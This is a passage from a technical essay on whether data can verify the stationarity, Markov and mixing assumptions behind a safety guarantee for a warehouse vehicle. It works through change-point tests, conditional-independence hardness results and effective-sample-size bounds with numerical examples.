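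One collision would still raise the exact upper limit on the danger per conflict from 0.0053 to 0.0074, and the mission bound to about 1.1%, above the accepted 1%. The developer would have to withhold the vehicle even though no test had shown that anything changed. But the new limit would be far below the true danger of 0.02, because it averages over 950 conflicts from before the change.

A developer who doubts that the older conflicts are still representative can use only the last 50. With no collisions among them, the exact method gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.005^(1/50), or 0.10, and the mission bound rises from 0.8% to about 14%. The difference comes entirely from the stationarity assumption that the first 950 conflicts were as dangerous as the last 50. The absence of collisions does little to confirm that assumption.

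Waiting for more data helps, but collisions can happen in the meantime. At the new level of danger, it would take about 150 conflicts to have a 95% chance of at least one collision, and the expected number of collisions by then is three. Methods that monitor the data as they arrive have the same problem if they count only collisions.

### A test for reinforcement-learning data

The vehicle's model has two unknown numbers, and a developer could test each one separately. Records from more complex systems have many states and several actions, and a change might affect only some combinations of state and action. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed a change-point test for such records in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe it as the first statistically sound stationarity test for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns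 from an existing record to choose actions that earn a high total reward.

The test does not compare transition probabilities. It compares the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected total future reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A reward k steps ahead counts with weight γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Li, Shi and colleagues distinguish several claims that people make when they call such a system stationary:

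- The transition probabilities and the average rewards are constant.
- The Q-function of every fixed way of acting is constant.
- The optimal Q-function is constant.
- The optimal way of acting is constant.

The paper proves that each claim implies the next when there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are bounded. It tests the third claim because the others are harder to test. With many state variables, the transition probabilities are difficult to model, and there are too many possible ways of acting to check them all.

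This choice matters for a guarantee because the transition probabilities can change while the optimal Q-function stays constant, for example when probability moves between two next states that are equally good for the agent. A change in the optimal Q-function does imply that the transition probabilities or the rewards changed. If the vehicle's reward counts only deliveries and a light collision does not delay the vehicle, the danger per conflict could quadruple without affecting the Q-function. A developer could avoid this problem by making the reward depend only on collisions. If the controller is also fixed, there is only one action to choose, and the Q-function measures the discounted number of collisions that the controller will cause.

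For each candidate date, the analyst estimates the optimal Q-function separately from the earlier and the later data. Each estimate comes from successive regressions that predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, each using the previous regression's estimate of that value. The analyst then takes the absolute difference between the two Q-functions and either averages it over the observed states and actions or takes its maximum, with or without dividing by the standard error. The analyst weights the result as in the formula for averages, and the test statistic is the largest weighted value over all dates outside the excluded ends. To estimate how large the statistic would be by chance, the analyst multiplies the regression errors by random normal numbers, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of these artificial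 statistics that exceed the real one.

Li, Shi and colleagues prove that the test's level approaches its nominal value as the number of subjects or the length of the record grows, and that its power approaches 1 for a single change that is large enough and not too close to either end of the record. The proofs assume, among other things, the Markov property and a form of fading memory. The size of change that their theorem requires grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes it about four times as large. A developer who cares about distant consequences therefore needs considerably more data.

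In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects, 100 time points and a change in the middle, they report that all three versions of the test kept to the 0.05 level. Power rose with the number of subjects and the amount of data from before the change, and gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones. They ran each setting 100 times, so a measured rejection rate near 5% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A hundred runs are enough to rule out large failures, but a true level of 8% could easily have gone unnoticed.

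The test failed in one simulation, which imitated a health study with 100 subjects, 50 time points and a change at time 25. When the analysed data began exactly at the change, the test rejected too often, even though the Q-function was constant throughout. Li, Shi and colleagues attribute this to the first few states after the change, which were still far from their new long-run distribution. The problem disappeared when the data began five time points later. The test can therefore reject when the rules are constant but the system has not yet reached its long-run distribution, as with the vehicle that starts every shift in the clear state.

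### The medical interns

They also applied the test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training in the United States for 26 weeks. Each week, a phone app had a one-in-four chance of sending an intern messages encouraging physical activity. The state consisted of recent step counts, sleep and mood, and the reward was the week's average step count. There was reason to expect the effect of the messages to change, because people may get used to them or tire of them. The researchers used the first 22 weeks for testing and learning, starting with the most recent of these weeks and extending the window backwards until the test rejected the hypothesis of no change.

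The test found at least one change among 141 interns in emergency medicine, and the current regime was estimated to have begun six weeks before the end of the 22-week period. It found evidence of at least two changes among 211 interns in paediatrics, and found no changes among 125 in family practice.

The paediatrics result shows how comparing earlier data with later data can miss changes. The p-values were low for windows of intermediate length and rose again for longer ones. Li, Shi and colleagues attribute this to a second change that roughly reversed the first, which made the data at both ends of a long window look similar. An analyst who tested only the full record might have concluded that nothing had changed.

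For family practice, the lack of a rejection is only weak evidence of stationarity. It was the smallest of the three groups, and many of its p-values were close to 1 partly because the researchers' method of combining repeated runs tends to push non-significant p-values upwards. The positive findings also need some caution, because testing up to 14 overlapping windows per specialty, each at the 0.05 level, could raise the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%.

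To test whether detecting a change was useful, the researchers learned one rule for sending messages from the data after the last detected change and another from all 22 weeks. They estimated the step counts under both rules from the final four weeks. In emergency medicine, discarding the older data increased the estimate by about 130 to 170 steps a day. In paediatrics, it reduced the estimate by about 40 to 110, apparently because the older data came from a period that resembled the current one. This evaluation also had to assume that nothing changed in the final four weeks, which is the same kind of assumption a guarantee makes about deployment.

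### Single paths that no test can reject

The limits so far have come from short records and late changes, but Shen and Wirjanto found one that remains even with endless data. Stationarity is a property of a probability distribution over possible histories, but the developer of a single vehicle observes only one history. Shen and Wirjanto therefore asked which individual infinite sequences, or paths, a stationarity test should accept.

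They define a set of paths by three conditions. Any pattern of values (for instance, a conflict followed by three clear steps) must either never occur or recur with a positive long-run frequency. The values must not escape to infinity, except for a negligible share of them. The stationary process reconstructed from the long-run frequencies must be ergodic. They prove that a stationary process produces a path in this set with probability 1. They also prove that if one runs a stationarity test on each position of a fixed-length window sliding along any path in the set, the long-run share of rejections is no higher than the test's level. This holds for every test whose rejection region satisfies a mild technical condition, which they say all the tests they review meet.

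Some paths in the set come from processes that are not stationary. One example is a sine wave with a fixed starting point, whose value, and therefore distribution, changes over time. The same wave with a random starting point is a stationary process, and one cannot tell from the path alone which of the two produced it.

The vehicle's conflicts, which are twice as frequent at night, are an example of this. The entry probability depends on the hour, so the process is not stationary. But its path is typical of a stationary process, namely the same daily cycle with the log started at a random hour. A test that rarely rejects a stationary process, whichever one it is, will therefore rarely reject this one when averaged over starting times. A longer log or a more refined test of the same type would not help. The pooled figure of 0.01 is right for missions spread evenly over day and night, but it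 is too low for missions that run only at night.

The theorem allows a test to detect changes in a finite record. Suppose the entry probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012 halfway through the 100,000 steps and stays there forever. The infinite path belongs to the set, because the first 50,000 steps don't affect long-run frequencies. The comparison of halves would still reject stationarity on the 100,000-step record more than 85% of the time. The theorem limits only the share of rejections over infinitely many windows, almost all of which lie after the change.

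A finite record also cannot show that a path belongs to the set. Whatever the vehicle's log contains, repeating it forever would produce a periodic path, which satisfies all three conditions, while following it with values that increase forever would produce a path that violates them.

The developer can account for the nightly cycle by recording the time of day. If the rate is twice as high at night and the vehicle takes half its steps then, the record should contain about 333 conflicts by day and 667 by night, a difference of more than ten standard errors. This test has high power because it uses information that the original log left out. Once the state includes the time of day, the transition probabilities can be constant again. In that case, the world's behaviour only appeared to change because the description of its state was incomplete.

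## Can data show that the present state is enough to predict the next?

If the vehicle's log omits the time of day, a recent conflict makes another one slightly more likely, because it suggests that it is night. The state "clear" then leaves out something about the past that helps to predict the next step. This violates the Markov property, which requires that, for every set B of next states,

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ in B | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ in B | Sₜ, Aₜ),

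where Sₜ is the state and Aₜ the action at time t. Statisticians call this conditional independence of the future and the past given the present. The future and the past may still be strongly related overall, as long as the relation disappears among moments that share the same state and action. To test the property, an analyst compares moments with the same present and different pasts. How hard this is depends mainly on how often the same present recurs.

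### Counting transitions

With a small number of states, every state recurs often, and the analyst can simply count. A process has order k if the last k states are enough to predict the next one, so the Markov property is order one. The classical test of order one collects all moments at which the system was in state j and arranges them in a table, with a row for each previous state i and a column for each next state k. If the property holds, all rows have the same proportions apart from chance. The expected count e in each cell is then the row total times the column total, divided by the table total, and the statistic is

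X² = sum over all cells of (n − e)²/e,

where n is the observed count. Under the Markov property it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose cut-off depends on the number of free comparisons (the degrees of freedom). With m states there are m tables with (m − 1)² free comparisons each, or m(m − 1)² in total.

Suppose that 10 of the vehicle's 1,000 conflicts began on the first clear step after an earlier conflict. The table for "clear" is then:

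| Previous state | Next state: conflict | Next state: clear | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Clear | 990 | 98,010 | 1% |

The rows have identical proportions, so X² is zero. The test has one degree of freedom, so the cut-off at the 0.05 level is 3.84. With 30 conflicts in the first row and 970 in the second, X² would be about 41. The test has roughly 80% power to detect a conflict probability that doubles after a conflict.

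The test would almost never detect that the time of day is missing. If the conflict rate is twice as high at night, two thirds of conflicts happen at night, and the probability of a conflict on the first clear step after another conflict is 0.0111 instead of 0.0100. The expected count in the first row would then be 11 conflicts instead of 10, a difference smaller than the chance variation of about 3. The previous state gives very little information about the hour, so the log has to record the hour itself.

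The test also cannot examine the danger of a conflict. The vehicle always enters a conflict from clear, so the table for "conflict" has only one row. To find out whether a conflict is more dangerous soon after another one, the analyst has to look further back, and the counts thin out quickly. Testing order k against order k + 1 involves mᵏ(m − 1)² free comparisons. For a system with ten states and 100,000 recorded transitions, this gives:

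| Order tested | Free comparisons | Cells | Average count per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five, which rules out the test of order three. Tests lose power even before counts get that low. If the past matters in only one of the 810 comparisons, an analyst who tests all of them together needs about 13 times as much data to reach 80% power as one who knows which comparison to test. With 8,100 comparisons, the ratio is about 40.

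### Predicting forwards and backwards

A continuous state, such as a speed of 1.3742… metres per second, almost never recurs exactly. The analyst therefore has to compare moments with similar present states, and separate the effect of the past from the effect of the small differences between those states.

In *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, Chen and Hong (2012) use characteristic functions to test whether the present state is enough to predict the next. The characteristic function of a random quantity S gives, for each frequency μ, the average of exp(iμS), which equals cos(μS) + i sin(μS). Two distributions are identical exactly when these averages agree at every frequency, so the test can compare averages instead of whole distributions. Chen and Hong estimate the averages for the current measurements, given the past ones, by fitting simple curves to nearby data points.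 In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) object that the method does not directly apply to processes with actions. It also performs poorly with many state variables, because few data points are then close to each other. Adding earlier readings to the state increases the number of variables.

Shi and colleagues replace the local curves with machine learning. Let Xₜ be the state and action at time t. A forward predictor φ estimates the average of exp(iμSₜ₊₁) given Xₜ, and a backward predictor ψ estimates the average of exp(iνXₜ₋₁) given Xₜ. Each leaves a prediction error. If the present contains everything relevant about the past, the two errors are unrelated, and

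E[ (exp(iμSₜ₊₁) − φ(μ | Xₜ)) × (exp(iνXₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | Xₜ)) ] = 0

at all frequencies μ and ν. If the past contains more information, the errors are related at some frequencies. The test also pairs the backward error at time t with forward errors several steps later.

If the Markov property holds, the product averages zero when either predictor is exact, even if the other is wrong. Statisticians call this double robustness. When both predictors are slightly wrong, the bias is about the product of their errors, so two errors of 0.05 produce a bias of about 0.0025. Each predictor's typical error therefore only has to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Without the backward predictor, a machine-learning method's errors would bias the statistic too much to allow a valid cut-off.

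In the published version, the analyst splits the trajectories into three groups, trains random forests (averages of many decision trees) on two of them and calculates the errors on the third, in rotation. The analyst then draws 100 random pairs of frequencies and calculates the average product for each pair at nine time gaps. Each average has a real and an imaginary part, which makes 1,800 numbers. The test statistic is the largest in absolute value after scaling for sample size, and the cut-off comes from simulating the largest of 1,800 normal variables with the same estimated correlations. Taking the maximum lets the test detect a departure that appears at only one frequency, but it raises the cut-off. If the 1,800 numbers were independent and equally variable, the cut-off would be about 4.2 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 used for a single number.

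Shi and colleagues prove that the false-rejection rate approaches the chosen level as either the number of trajectories or their length grows. The proof assumes that the logged actions depended only on the current state, that the predictors are accurate enough, and that dependence fades quickly in long records. It also assumes that the transition probabilities stay constant, which is part of the hypothesis under test.

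In the first simulation, 10 to 20 artificial diabetes patients follow a fourth-order process for 1,344 hours. The test rejected order four and above about as rarely as intended in almost all settings, and it rejected lower orders more often as the number of patients grew. The second simulation is a standard puzzle in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and an agent hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. Because the agent never sees the tiger, every earlier sound remains informative and no finite order is correct. With 50 to 200 games of 20 steps, the test at the 0.1 level rejected the proposed finite order well over half the time in almost all settings, but it did so less often as the analyst included more past sounds in the state. An analyst who keeps adding history until the test stops rejecting may therefore settle on a finite order when the real problem is a hidden variable.

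The researchers applied the same procedure to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state consisted of hourly blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The p-values for orders one to four were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at a level of 0.01 the procedure stopped at order four. The evidence against predicting from a single hour is very strong. The evidence for order four is weaker, since at a level of 0.1 the procedure would have rejected it too. As a check, the researchers learned insulin rules from states of each length and estimated the long-run reward on held-out patients. Order four did best at −52.6, followed closely by order eight at −54.9, while order one scored −90.8. With only three patients in each test set, the difference between orders four and eight means little.

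### Human and automated driving

Road vehicles provide a test closer to the warehouse. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) examined trajectories of cars following another car in *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors*. The state consisted of both cars' speeds and the gap between them, and the action was the following car's acceleration. One data set came from Lyft's self-driving fleet, and the other from road experiments by the CATS Lab, a transport research group, in which the automated cars used adaptive cruise control. They applied a later version of the forward-backward test to each trajectory separately and recorded the lowest Markov order, from one to ten, that the test did not reject. They give the orders in seconds because their time step was one second.

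| Data and driver | Trajectories | Passed order one at level 0.01 | Passed order one at level 0.05 | Mean order at 0.01 / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft, automated | 21 | 81% | 71% | 1.48 / 1.81 |
| Lyft, human | 134 | 67% | 60% | 1.49 / 2.11 |
| CATS Lab, automated | 54 | 54% | 33% | 1.74 / 2.63 |
| CATS Lab, human | 61 | 31% | 25% | 3.18 / 4.13 |

Li, Meng and colleagues treat a p-value above the significance level as "indicating the presence of the Markov property". But failing to reject the property does not show that it holds, as explained earlier. In the table, lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the share of automated CATS Lab trajectories counted as having the property from 33% to 54%, even though the trajectories are the same. They also do not report the test's power on trajectories this short.

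The rejections are more informative. If every trajectory had the property and the test wrongly rejected only as often as its level specifies, 99% would pass at the 0.01 level and 95% at the 0.05 level. All four groups passed much less often, so for many trajectories two speeds and a gap were probably not enough to predict the next second. But some of the apparent memory may come from the data processing. The Lyft trajectories had gone through smoothing filters, which mix neighbouring readings, and the researchers filled gaps in the CATS Lab positions by interpolation. Measurement noise has a similar effect, because several noisy readings locate a car better than one. Noise is a larger part of the variation in steady traffic, which might explain why both kinds of driver showed higher orders when cruising than when repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

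The researchers conclude that automated cars follow the property more closely than human drivers. In the Lyft data, the difference between 81% and 67% could be due to chance, since there were only 21 automated trajectories. These were also shorter, averaging 78 seconds compared with 97, so the test had less power to reject the property for them. The CATS Lab comparison is fairer because all its trajectories last 120 seconds. Human drivers' mean order was significantly higher at both levels in that comparison, but the trajectories are segments of longer drives by only a few vehicles.

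### How the past can hide in the present

Tests for continuous states also face a limit in principle. Suppose the developer records three consecutive states from each of many independent missions and tests whether the first helps predict the third, given the second. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, consider all distributions of such triples that have a probability density. They prove that if a test's false-rejection rate is at most α for every conditionally independent distribution, its power is at most α against every conditionally dependent one. This holds for any number of missions, even if all readings lie in a known range. At the 0.05 level, no valid test therefore has more power than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

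The proof constructs a conditionally independent imitation of any dependent distribution. Take a process in which the first state does influence the third directly. Round the first state to finitely many binary digits and write those digits into the second state, far behind the point. The second state changes by a minute amount, but someone who knew where to look could now read the first state from it. Given the altered second state, the first adds nothing to the prediction of the third, so the altered process is conditionally independent. Its data are almost identical to those of the original process, so any test that often rejects the original will reject the imitation about as often. A valid test may reject the imitation with probability at most α, so it cannot reject the original more often either. (For tests with very irregular rejection regions, the proof needs a further argument that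 chooses among many possible hiding places.)

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example in which the thirtieth decimal place of one variable influences two others. Those two look strongly dependent on each other, and the first variable appears irrelevant, although it accounts for all of the dependence.

A test that claims to be valid for every continuous process must be valid even for unrealistic ones, such as a speedometer that stores the previous speed in its thirtieth decimal place. Such a test also has no power against some large departures from conditional independence. Shah and Peters show that, for bounded data, some of these undetectable distributions are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent one, which is far more than the vehicle's tolerance of 0.00002 per step.

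### A weaker requirement on validity

Most tests used in practice meet a weaker condition than the theorem requires, called pointwise asymptotic level. For each process that satisfies the premise, their false-rejection rate eventually falls to the chosen level, but there may be no amount of data that is enough for every process. The t-test for a zero mean is an example. Among distributions with finite variance, it eventually detects any non-zero mean, although no test that is valid for all these distributions at once has any power.

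Two earlier papers had claimed or implied that conditional independence has tests with the same properties, but their proofs contained errors. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, September 2026) settled the question. It shows that for every test with pointwise level α, and every margin ε > 0, there is a dependent distribution for which the test's power stays at or below α + ε in the long run. This holds even if all the dependent distributions must have smooth densities. So no such test is guaranteed to detect every violation, even with unlimited data.

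The weaker requirement does allow something that the stronger one rules out. Sutherland defines a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, which is zero only under conditional independence and which an analyst can estimate with increasing accuracy from any distribution. For a chosen threshold δ, the paper constructs a test whose rejection probability approaches

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ).

When Δ is zero, this equals α. When Δ is at least the threshold δ, it equals 1, and for smaller departures it lies in between. With enough data, a test at the 0.05 level detects a departure half as large as the threshold about 52.5% of the time. The threshold therefore works like a tolerance. If it shrank towards zero as data accumulated, the test could detect every departure, but for some conditionally independent distribution, the probability of false rejection would come arbitrarily close to 1 at some sample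 sizes, however large.

This is of limited help to the developer. A guarantee rests on a record of fixed length, and at any such length a test with pointwise level may falsely reject some processes much more often than α. The developer would also have to translate Δ, a weighted sum over many sets of states, into collision risk.

### Errors that come from prediction

In practice, these tests fail mostly because of poor predictions, not because of information in the thirtieth decimal place. A study by He and colleagues traced most false rejections to poor predictions in a widely used family of tests that, like the forward-backward test, predict two quantities from a third and check whether the prediction errors are related. If both predictors miss the same bend in the curve, both errors are large in the same places, and the test finds a relation that comes only from the predictors. In one pair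 of simulations, the false-rejection rates were 21% and 10%, depending on whether the predictions and the suspected dependence involved the same variables.

A larger test sample can make this worse. The cut-off for their statistic shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the bias from a fixed pair of predictors stays the same. With enough test data, the statistic will almost certainly exceed the cut-off even when the premise is true, so the predictors have to improve as the test sample grows. In another simulation with 200 test points, false rejections rose sharply for some settings when the predictors were trained on 200 observations, but stayed under control when they were trained on 1,000.

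The tests also miss real dependence. In simulations by He and colleagues, the correlation between two quantities was positive for some values of the present and negative for others, and averaged zero. Shah and Peters's test averages the product of the two prediction errors over all values of the present, so it cannot detect this pattern with any amount of data. A test applied to narrower ranges of the present can detect it if the ranges have a suitable width. Choosing the width that gives the strongest signal increases power, but when the predictors are poor, this choice tends to pick out their errors and also increases false rejections.

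For a vehicle, this could happen if an earlier hard brake makes the next stop longer at high speed and shorter at low speed. The developer might know this from the brakes' design and test the two speed ranges separately. Without that knowledge, a pass could just mean that the two effects cancelled.

### Restricting the class of processes

The impossibility result depends on the present being continuous. Shah and Peters note that if the present takes only a few values, the analyst can split the data by value and test ordinary independence within each group. Shuffling the pasts within a group shows how large the statistic would be by chance, which gives an exact level without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Sutherland proves the stronger result that, for any discrete present, some test keeps to its level at every sample size and errs only finitely many times as independent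 observations accumulate.

The vehicle's three-state model falls in this class. Rounded sensor readings are also discrete, but three readings with 1,000 possible values each make a billion states, and a record of 100,000 steps would hardly ever revisit one. Grouping the readings into a few dozen cells solves that problem, but the data then test whether the current cell is enough to predict the next, not whether the exact readings are. A car that was in a higher speed range a moment ago is probably near the top of its current range, so the previous cell can help to predict the next one even if the exact speed would have been a sufficient state.

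Grouping works if the distribution of the next state changes only slowly with the present. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) study tests that shuffle the data within groups of similar presents. In the simplest version, the analyst sorts the observations by present reading and pairs neighbours. For each pair, the analyst bets that the observation with the larger past reading also has the larger next reading. If the present is sufficient and the two present readings are nearly equal, the bet wins about half the time. With 1,000 independent pairs, the test rejects sufficiency at the 0.05 level if the bet wins 527 or more times. If the past makes the bet win 55% of the time, the test has about 93% power.

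Chen and colleagues bound how far the false-rejection rate can exceed its level, and the bounds depend on how much the distributions vary within a group. They also show that, if the distributions are smooth enough, even groups of two lose at most a constant amount of power compared with the best possible test. This smoothness assumption resembles the Lipschitz assumption a developer already makes when treating a cell as one state, so the test need not add a new kind of premise. However, its result is only as reliable as the smoothness assumption.

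A stronger restriction makes the test simpler still. Naepels and Panaretos (2026), in *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints*, describe the Markov property as falsifiable and mainly consider Gaussian processes, in which any set of readings jointly follows a normal distribution. For such a process with mean zero and covariance K, the property holds exactly when

K(s, t) = K(s, u)K(u, t)/K(u, u) for all times s ≤ u ≤ t.

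If speeds are jointly Gaussian and the present speed is enough to predict the next, a correlation of 0.9 between speeds one second apart implies a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between speeds two seconds apart. Suppose 1,000 independent runs show 0.85 instead. The correlation between the first and third speeds, given the second, is then (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21, more than six standard errors from zero, so the data decisively refute the premise that the present speed is enough. Without the Gaussian assumption, the two-second correlation can be 0.81 even when the present speed is not enough, for example if past speeds affect only how variable the next speed is.

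Once the developer restricts the class of processes, data can refute the claim that the present state is enough to predict the next. The developer has to justify that restriction from knowledge of the system.

### Repeated conflicts

Rare events are still a problem when states are discrete, even though such states have no hidden digits. Suppose the 10 conflicts that began on the first clear step after an earlier conflict each had a 10% chance of ending in a collision, because the vehicle had not yet regained a safe position, while the other 990 conflicts were harmless. The danger of a conflict would then depend on what happened two steps earlier, which violates the Markov property.

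The probability that none of the ten repeats ends in a collision is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In that case the record is the same as the one the developer certified. The number of repeats doesn't reveal a problem either, since the Markov property predicts ten. A single collision among the repeats would have been strong evidence, because if all conflicts were equally dangerous, a collision would have only a 1% chance of occurring in one of those ten.

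While the old controller is in use, the false premise does no harm. The average danger per conflict is 0.001, well below the certified limit of 0.0053, and the mission risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose a new controller returns to full speed sooner, so that half of all conflicts are repeats, while the total number of conflicts stays the same. The developer measures the entry frequency again and finds that it is still 0.01. If a conflict is equally dangerous whatever came before it, the old limit on the danger still applies, and the model still gives a mission risk of at most 0.8%. In fact, a mission has about one conflict on average, half of the conflicts are repeats, and one repeat in ten ends in a collision, so the risk is about 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. (An exact calculation gives a little over 4%, because repeats cluster in the same missions.)

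An order test on the new controller's log would quickly show that conflicts now cluster. Among 20 conflicts there would be about ten repeats, compared with the 0.2 expected under the Markov property. The developer would learn that the state should include whether a conflict has just ended, but would not learn how dangerous the repeats are.

Adding this information to the state splits the 1,000 logged conflicts into 990 ordinary ones and 10 repeats. With no collisions in either group, the upper limit for ordinary conflicts stays at 0.0053, but the limit for repeats is 1 − 0.005^(1/10), or 0.41. The mission bound for the old controller rises from 0.8% to about 2%, already more than the warehouse accepts, and the bound for the new controller is well above 10%. The confidence also falls to 98%, because the model now has four unknown probabilities instead of two.

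Under the old controller, repeats occur about once in 10,000 steps. At the assumed collision risk, a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision would require 29 repeats, or about 290,000 steps. If repeats never caused collisions, lowering the upper limit on their collision risk to 0.0053 would take 1,000 repeats, or about ten million steps.

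## Can data show that distant observations are nearly independent?

If no convenient state contains everything relevant about the past, the developer can instead assume mixing, which means that observations far enough apart in time are nearly independent. For example, conflicts a minute apart may share a cause, but conflicts a week apart would be almost as informative as separate experiments.

Grouping conflicts into clusters of ten with a shared outcome raised the vehicle's mission bound from 0.8% to about 8%. If the 1,000 conflicts came from 50 episodes, each with 20 conflicts that share an outcome, the upper limit on the danger per conflict is 10% instead of 0.5%. A developer who relies only on the last 50 conflicts gets the same limit. The mission bound is then 100 × 0.0151 × 0.10, or 15% (about 14% if solved exactly).

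Even 15% is too low, because entries into conflict cluster in the same episodes, so their frequency is also less certain. If the 100,000 steps carry only as much information as 5,000 independent steps, the Hoeffding limit on the entry probability rises from 0.0151 to 0.033, and the mission bound rises to 33%. A developer who knows about the episodes can derive a tighter bound. If every mission falls within one episode, all its conflicts have the same outcome, so the risk is at most 10%, which is still ten times what the warehouse accepts.

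The log can show that conflicts come close together. It cannot show whether they share outcomes, because all 1,000 had the same outcome anyway.

### Mixing coefficients and effective sample size

Mixing coefficients measure how much dependence is left after m steps. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, study the two most common kinds. The coefficient α(m) is the largest possible value of

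|Pr(U and V) − Pr(U) Pr(V)|,

where U is any event up to some moment and V is any event at least m steps later. The coefficient β(m) is stricter. It is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the past and the later future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A process is α-mixing or β-mixing if the corresponding coefficient falls to zero as m grows.

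The coefficients give an effective sample size. Let p be the probability of a conflict at any one step. By the definition of α(m), the covariance between conflicts at two steps m apart is at most α(m). The variance of the observed frequency over n steps is therefore at most [p(1 − p) + 2‖α‖]/n, where ‖α‖ is the sum α(1) + α(2) + … . Independent steps would give p(1 − p)/n, so the n dependent steps are worth at least

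n / (1 + 2‖α‖/(p(1 − p)))

independent ones. With p = 0.01 and ‖α‖ = 0.1, the vehicle's 100,000 steps may be worth only about 4,700. Rare events suffer most, because p(1 − p) is small and even weak dependence can outweigh it.

A variance does not give an exact confidence limit, so analysts often cut the record into blocks instead. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, use this technique and trace it to Bernstein in 1927. For the vehicle, the developer could keep stretches as long as one mission and discard the steps between them. Treating k such stretches as independent, when gaps of a steps separate them, changes the probability of any result by at most (k − 1)β(a). If the developer allows 0.005 for this error and 0.005 for the count, a record of 100,000 steps without a collision gives these bounds at 99%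 confidence:

| Gap (steps) | Stretches kept | Bound on mission risk | Largest β allowed at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 1.1% | 0.00001 |
| 400 | 200 | 2.6% | 0.000025 |
| 900 | 100 | 5.2% | 0.00005 |
| 1,900 | 50 | 10% | 0.0001 |

The calculation needs stationarity but not the Markov property or a list of states. If dependence fades within 100 steps, giving up the Markov property only raises the bound from 0.8% to 1.1%. If dependence takes 1,900 steps to fade, the same record is nearly useless.

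### Measuring the coefficients from one run

McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) estimate β(a) with histograms in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*. The analyst divides the range of the observations into bins and counts how often two stretches of d steps, separated by a steps, fall into each combination of bins. The estimate is half the total absolute difference between these frequencies and those expected if the two stretches were independent. A longer version, *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011), reports that the method recovers known mixing rates well in simple simulations.

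The estimate can be wrong because the counts vary by chance and because stretches of d steps miss any dependence that appears only in longer stretches. The second error disappears if the process is Markov of order d. Otherwise d has to grow with the length of the record, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with d. If the log records only whether each step was a conflict, two ten-step stretches have more than a million possible combinations, ten times the number of steps in the vehicle's record.

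Even with d = 1, the method is too coarse to check the limits in the table above. If the vehicle's steps were independent, chance variation in the counts would still produce an estimate of about 0.00005, five times the value allowed at a gap of 100 steps.

The method assumes that the process is stationary and β-mixing, so it can estimate how fast dependence fades but cannot test whether it fades. Hsu and colleagues point out that the convergence rates depend on the unknown mixing coefficients, so an analyst cannot use them to construct a confidence interval. Khaleghi and Lugosi write that they could not verify some of the theory's main claims because the presentation was too imprecise.

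An analyst can measure strong dependence at short gaps much more easily than a coefficient of 0.00001 at long gaps. Inferring the small coefficient from the short-gap measurements requires knowing how the dependence decays as the gap grows.

### Markov chains

In a finite Markov chain that can reach every state from any other and does not cycle, the dependence between two observations decays exponentially with the number of steps between them. The mixing time t is the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of every set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. Observations about t steps apart are practically independent, so n steps are equivalent to roughly n/t independent draws.

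Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) gave the first procedure for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run, in an earlier version of the 2017 paper. The analyst does not need to know any parameters of the chain, and the interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The chain must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i.

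For such a chain, the speed of mixing depends on the spectral gap γ. This is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, ignoring signs. If π is the long-run probability of the rarest state, then

(1/γ − 1) ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/γ) ln(4/π).

To estimate γ, the analyst counts the transitions, forms a symmetric matrix from their frequencies and computes its eigenvalues. Hsu and colleagues prove that a refined version of this estimate needs about 1/(πγ) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For any estimator and any record of at most 1/(4π) steps, there is a two-state chain, in which each state has long-run probability at least π, for which the estimate of γ is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. This is because a record that short may never visit the rarer state, and the speed of mixing depends partly on how quickly the chain leaves that state.

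In the vehicle's model, about 1% of steps are conflicts and every conflict ends after one step, so γ is close to 1 and a few hundred steps might be enough. But the calculation assumes the Markov property, which the developer was trying to avoid assuming. If "clear" and "conflict" leave out something that affects the next step, the data don't come from the two-state Markov chain used to compute the interval.

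### A regime that has not started

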